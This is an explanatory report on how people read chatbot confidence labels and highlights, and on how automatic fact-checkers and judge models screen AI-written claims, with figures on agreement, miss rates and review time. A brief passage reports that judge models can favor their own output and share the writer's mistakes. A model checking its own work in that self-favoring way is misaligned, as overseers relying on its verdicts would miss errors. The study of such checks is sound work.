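Some products could display these signals as labels or percentages. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied how people interpret such labels and how the labels affect their opinions of an answer.

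In initial interviews, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a calibrated 85% would mislead anyone who thought it meant the answer had already been checked.

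In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer to a health question. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of sources and cautious or confident wording, or none of these. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

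| Participants who saw some sign of confidence | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The confidence level and the answer's actual correctness had small effects on the ratings, of about the same size. One wrong answer gave a maximum daily dose of 7,400 mg for a drug whose real maximum is 2,400 mg. The kind of indicator also made little difference, and ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

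The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows whether an answer is right doesn't need a label predicting it.

The experiment does not show whether confidence labels help people catch errors. Warren and colleagues measured perceptions and never asked participants to accept or reject an answer. The labels also could not have helped participants spot errors, because the researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike. A test of error detection would need labels that are usually correct and a decision that depends on them.

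### Highlighting the doubtful words

A single score for a whole answer does not show which part to check. One interviewee suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold with a request to fact-check them. Warren and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that tested similar designs. In an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often. In a study by Hyo Jin Do and colleagues, highlighting based on factuality ratings made answers easier to check and increased trust.

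The increase in wrong rejections is consistent with people treating a highlight as proof that a claim is false. In the example with 1,000 names and dates, a reader who deleted everything the probe flagged would remove 70 invented items and 90 genuine ones. A reader who looked up all 160 could keep the genuine ones, so the harm from false alarms depends on how easily the reader can find the evidence.

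Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. In one version, a colored line under each quotation showed how closely it matched the source, from green for a strong match to red for a weak one. Clicking on the quotation opened the document at the right place. The colors came from comparing each quotation with its source, so they did not measure the model's uncertainty.

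Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times with the colored lines and 3.5 times without them. Much of the increase probably came from having more to hover over, since 95% of the hovers were on the lines. Hovers on the ordinary citation numbers fell from about 90 in total to 30. But the colors directed attention, because participants hovered over each poorly matching quotation several times as often as each well-matched one. They also opened more source documents with the lines, an average of 2.6 compared with 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance.

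The warnings were also accurate. The researchers checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, mostly because the model had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They did not check the roughly 1,250 green ones, so the number of errors the colors missed is unknown. Participants trusted the version with colors more, rating it 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.6 for the version without them, but the study did not measure whether they removed the bad quotations from their work.

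## Can automatic checks reduce what a person has to review?

A program produced the colored lines in the storytelling experiment by comparing each quotation with its source. Developers build similar checkers for paraphrased claims so that a person can concentrate on the claims that fail. This can save a lot of time, but a reviewer who looks only at failed claims never sees the errors the checker misses.

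### From text to labels

The checker that Xu and colleagues used on Google's AI Overviews is typical. A model first rewrote each overview as a list of atomic claims, replacing pronouns with names and dropping headings and repetition. After the program fetched the cited pages, the model received the numbered claims with the text of all the pages, and returned a label, a confidence score and the supporting passage for each claim. In ProvenanceTrace, the system by Saxena and colleagues, a company can also use the labels to block unsupported claims or send them to a reviewer.

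Errors can enter when a model extracts claims from a text, before any checking starts. Two annotators compared 1,379 of the claims in Xu and colleagues' study with the overviews they came from. Only 24 were faulty, half of them because they made no sense on their own. The model had also left out 273 facts, about 17% of the total, and 62 of the 100 overviews had at least one missing. Those facts never get a label, so a reviewer who reads only flagged claims will not see them.

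Claims that lose their context used to be a bigger problem. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected test examples from 14 sets and used a model to discard statements that were unclear or impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," which removed about 42% of the examples. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only 13 of 410 claims (3.2%) needed the surrounding text.

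When a model rewrites a claim so that it stands alone, it may replace what is in the text with information from its training. If a report gives the wrong year for a treaty and the model silently corrects it, the checker will pass a claim that isn't in the report. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found such substitutions in 0.2% to 0.5% of claims under ordinary instructions, but did not measure how many errors they hide. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids the problem by copying claims word for word, which can leave it unclear what pronouns refer to. Splitting claims too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers often accept a claim with several parts when the evidence covers only some of them.

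### Entailment classifiers and judge models

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that one implies the other. Agnoli and colleagues used one, HallOumi, on medical overviews. Web pages were often too long for it, so they ran it on overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if the classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of being supported in any one window, and a paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. A two-sentence paragraph could therefore pass with one unsupported sentence. A sentence could also fail because its evidence was spread across distant parts of the page.

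A judge model is a general language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. It can combine evidence from different parts of a page, but it usually costs more to run. Seo and colleagues compared 12 general models with MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for checking. They calculated the harmonic mean of precision and recall separately for supported and unsupported claims, then averaged the two. MiniCheck scored 81, compared with 86 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67 for Llama 3.1 8B. MiniCheck lagged most on claims that require combining several facts. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the general models.

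Those models date from early 2025 or before. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used three newer judges to compare 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro with transcripts and descriptions of the YouTube videos it cited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a judge on clinical claims and the quotations attached to them. This is how often each checker agreed with people.

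| Checker | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi (Agnoli and colleagues) | 100 statements from medical overviews | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Xu and colleagues) | 100 claims from AI Overviews | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello) | Two samples of about 100 claims citing videos | 90% and 95% |
| GPT-5.2 (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello) | The same samples | 82% and 94% |
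| Grok 4.1 Fast (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello) | The same samples | 80% and 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*Verifiable by Construction*) | 70 claims with quotations | 91% and 89% |

Grok 4.1 Fast did much better in one study than in the other. Video transcripts are messier than articles. Also, the annotators for the overviews worked from the pages the model had already matched to each claim, which may have made agreement more likely. An accuracy figure for a checker therefore applies only to the kind of material in the test.

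In *Verifiable by Construction*, the two annotators agreed with each other on 91% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with them about as often. In all 14 of its disagreements with an annotator, the judge gave the lower grade, which is the better kind of mistake for screening.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on answers to general questions, automatic labelers agreed with a person much less often than two people agreed with each other. This was partly because some labelers measured whether an answer matched a reference, while the people judged whether it was factually correct. Telling the models that served as judges to assess correctness reduced this bias for most of them.

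### Strict judges, ambiguous claims and shared mistakes

For the same claims citing videos, the share called unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, mostly because it more readily called claims overstated. Switching judges could therefore give a reviewer several times as many flags for the same text. *Verify with Caution* (2025) also found that the errors automatic checkers make when estimating accuracy vary from system to system, so a checker tested on one chatbot may be less reliable on another.

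Some disagreements have no right answer. Seo and colleagues examined 344 of their 1,749 test examples by hand and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In one, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" were the same football team. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases dropped MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models. The researchers only examined examples where a model had disagreed with the original label, so mistakes that the models shared with the labels went uncorrected. The corrected scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

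A checker can also fail because it has only part of the source. Xu and colleagues could read only the opening of each of 262 paywalled pages, so the "not addressed" category may include some supported claims.

The hardest errors to detect are those that the checker shares with the writer. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that judge models can favor their own output. If a model drops "artificial" from a claim about nests, it may again treat the difference as unimportant when it checks the claim. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote answers with deliberate errors and then checked them. It flagged all 104 wrong sentences and only 19 of 501 sound ones. High scores on planted errors are weak evidence that a model will catch its unintentional ones, because a model that misreads a document when writing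 may misread it the same way when checking.

Checking a model's work with another company's model seems sensible, though a related model is not always worse. Gemini 3 Flash checked the work of an older Gemini model and caught all 46 unsupported claims that one annotator found.

### Reading only the flagged claims

At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 200 claims takes about 2 hours 33 minutes with full articles (45.8 seconds each), 1 hour 50 minutes with source passages (33.0 seconds) and 1 hour 25 minutes with AI explanations (25.4 seconds). However, people who used the explanations missed more than half of the errors. Finding evidence takes far longer than reading it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who researched sentences on the web averaged about 25 an hour, a rate at which 200 would take eight hours.

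Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, 11% of them unsupported, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, and a checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 88 of the 110 unsupported claims and misses 22. It also flags 89 of the 890 supported claims, bringing the total flagged to 177. Reading the flagged claims with their passages takes 1 hour 37 minutes, compared with 9 hours 10 minutes for all 1,000.

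If *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *d* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims it wrongly flags, the share of unsupported claims among those that pass is

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Here that is 22 out of 823, or 2.7%. The same checker gives very different results when *b* changes.

| Unsupported at the start | Flagged | Unsupported among flagged | Missed | Unsupported among passed |
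|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 | 14% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 11% | 177 | 50% | 22 | 2.7% |
| 25% | 275 | 73% | 50 | 6.9% |
| 50% | 450 | 89% | 100 | 18.2% |

The last row is close to what auditors found for medical overviews and many deep research reports. In that case, nearly one in five claims that pass the check would be unsupported, so a reviewer could not safely skip those claims. When few claims are unsupported, the ones that pass are fairly safe to skip, but most flags are false alarms, and a reviewer may start to ignore the flags.

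People also miss errors in the claims they do read. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study who had source passages caught about 81% of the wrong answers. At that rate, someone who read all 1,000 claims in the 11% example would catch about 89 of the 110 errors, and someone who read only the flagged claims would catch about 71. Screening would cut review time by 82% and let through 18 more errors.

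Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error could do. A report with 200 claims would contain four or five missed errors on average, which may be tolerable in background notes for a meeting. The checker would have to catch more than 95% of the unsupported claims to bring that average below one. For a drug dose, a legal deadline or a figure that a decision depends on, the reviewer should read the source however the checker labels the claim.

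### Auditing the claims that passed

A reviewer rarely knows the error rate of a new batch of reports, or how well the checker works on them, but can find out more by checking a random sample of the claims that passed. In the 11% example, a sample of 30 has a 56% chance of including at least one of the 22 misses. A sample of 100 raises that to 94%, and takes 55 minutes to check with passages. But it would find fewer than three of the 22 on average, so sampling is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the checker.

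Finding no errors in a small sample also doesn't show that errors are rare. If *n* randomly chosen claims contain no errors, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the overall error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that fewer than 1% of the claims that passed the automatic checks are unsupported, a reviewer would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. One report may not contain that many claims, so organizations would need to pool their audits across many reports.

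Published tests of checkers contain small audits of this kind. Agnoli and colleagues' coders judged 100 statements. HallOumi passed 54 of them, and three of those were unsupported, so the true rate of unsupported statements among those it passes could be from 1% to 15%. In one of the samples of claims citing videos, Gemini 3 Flash passed 50 claims and the annotator rejected none of them, so the true rate could still be around 6%.

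Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their checker on a much larger sample of 1,918 sentences by Gemini. The checker searched the web to decide whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

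The researchers then replaced the checker's verdict with the majority vote on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. On those sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the checker had found. But these figures imply that the checker was wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, or 7.7%. Even when people saw the evidence, about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person would have reviewed.

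The gain also depended on having several people rate each sentence. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individuals with the evidence were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the majority vote. With a single reviewer, overall accuracy would have been a little under 90%.

### How labels change the review

A label can draw someone's attention to an error or lead them to accept a wrong verdict. Kamei and colleagues tested highlights based on GPT-5's labels. Twelve people read AI answers about fictional company documents, which they could open at any time, and took a short quiz on the facts.

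| What people saw | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One color for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradictions and missing evidence | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and explanations | 86.9% |

Highlights clearly helped, though this checker was unusually accurate. Participants tended to rank versions with more information as more useful, but explanations brought no measurable gain over colors alone. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels on half the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

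Jain and colleagues tested labels on sentences that their checker found doubtful, where the labels were least reliable. When people saw the checker's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse than unaided on the sentences it got wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right, without reducing it where the checker was wrong. Presenting an argument for each verdict also prevented overreliance, but people did no better than without help.

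The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% among participants from the same pool. The evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the doubtful sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Experienced reviewers may therefore do best to judge a flagged claim from its source before seeing the checker's verdict, though the experiments did not test that order.

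### Supported claims that are still wrong

A checker that compares claims with their cited sources would pass the mistaken 83% figure for marten predation, because the 2025 paper states it. A checker that runs its own search, like the one at Google DeepMind, might detect the conflict with the 2024 study, but only if its search returned that study.

A checker that starts from the written claims cannot find omissions. When GPT-4.1 graded the medical overviews against physicians' criteria, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. Catching omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain, and Agnoli and colleagues had one only because physicians had written criteria for every question.

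Pass and fail labels are not enough for disputed facts. Xu and colleagues' checker had a label for disagreement between cited pages, but it could not detect a dispute if the overview cited only one side. Jain and colleagues let people rate a sentence as "disputed", then counted that rating as "inaccurate" when scoring the results. A reviewer who saw only the "inaccurate" label could not tell a false claim from one on which experts disagree.
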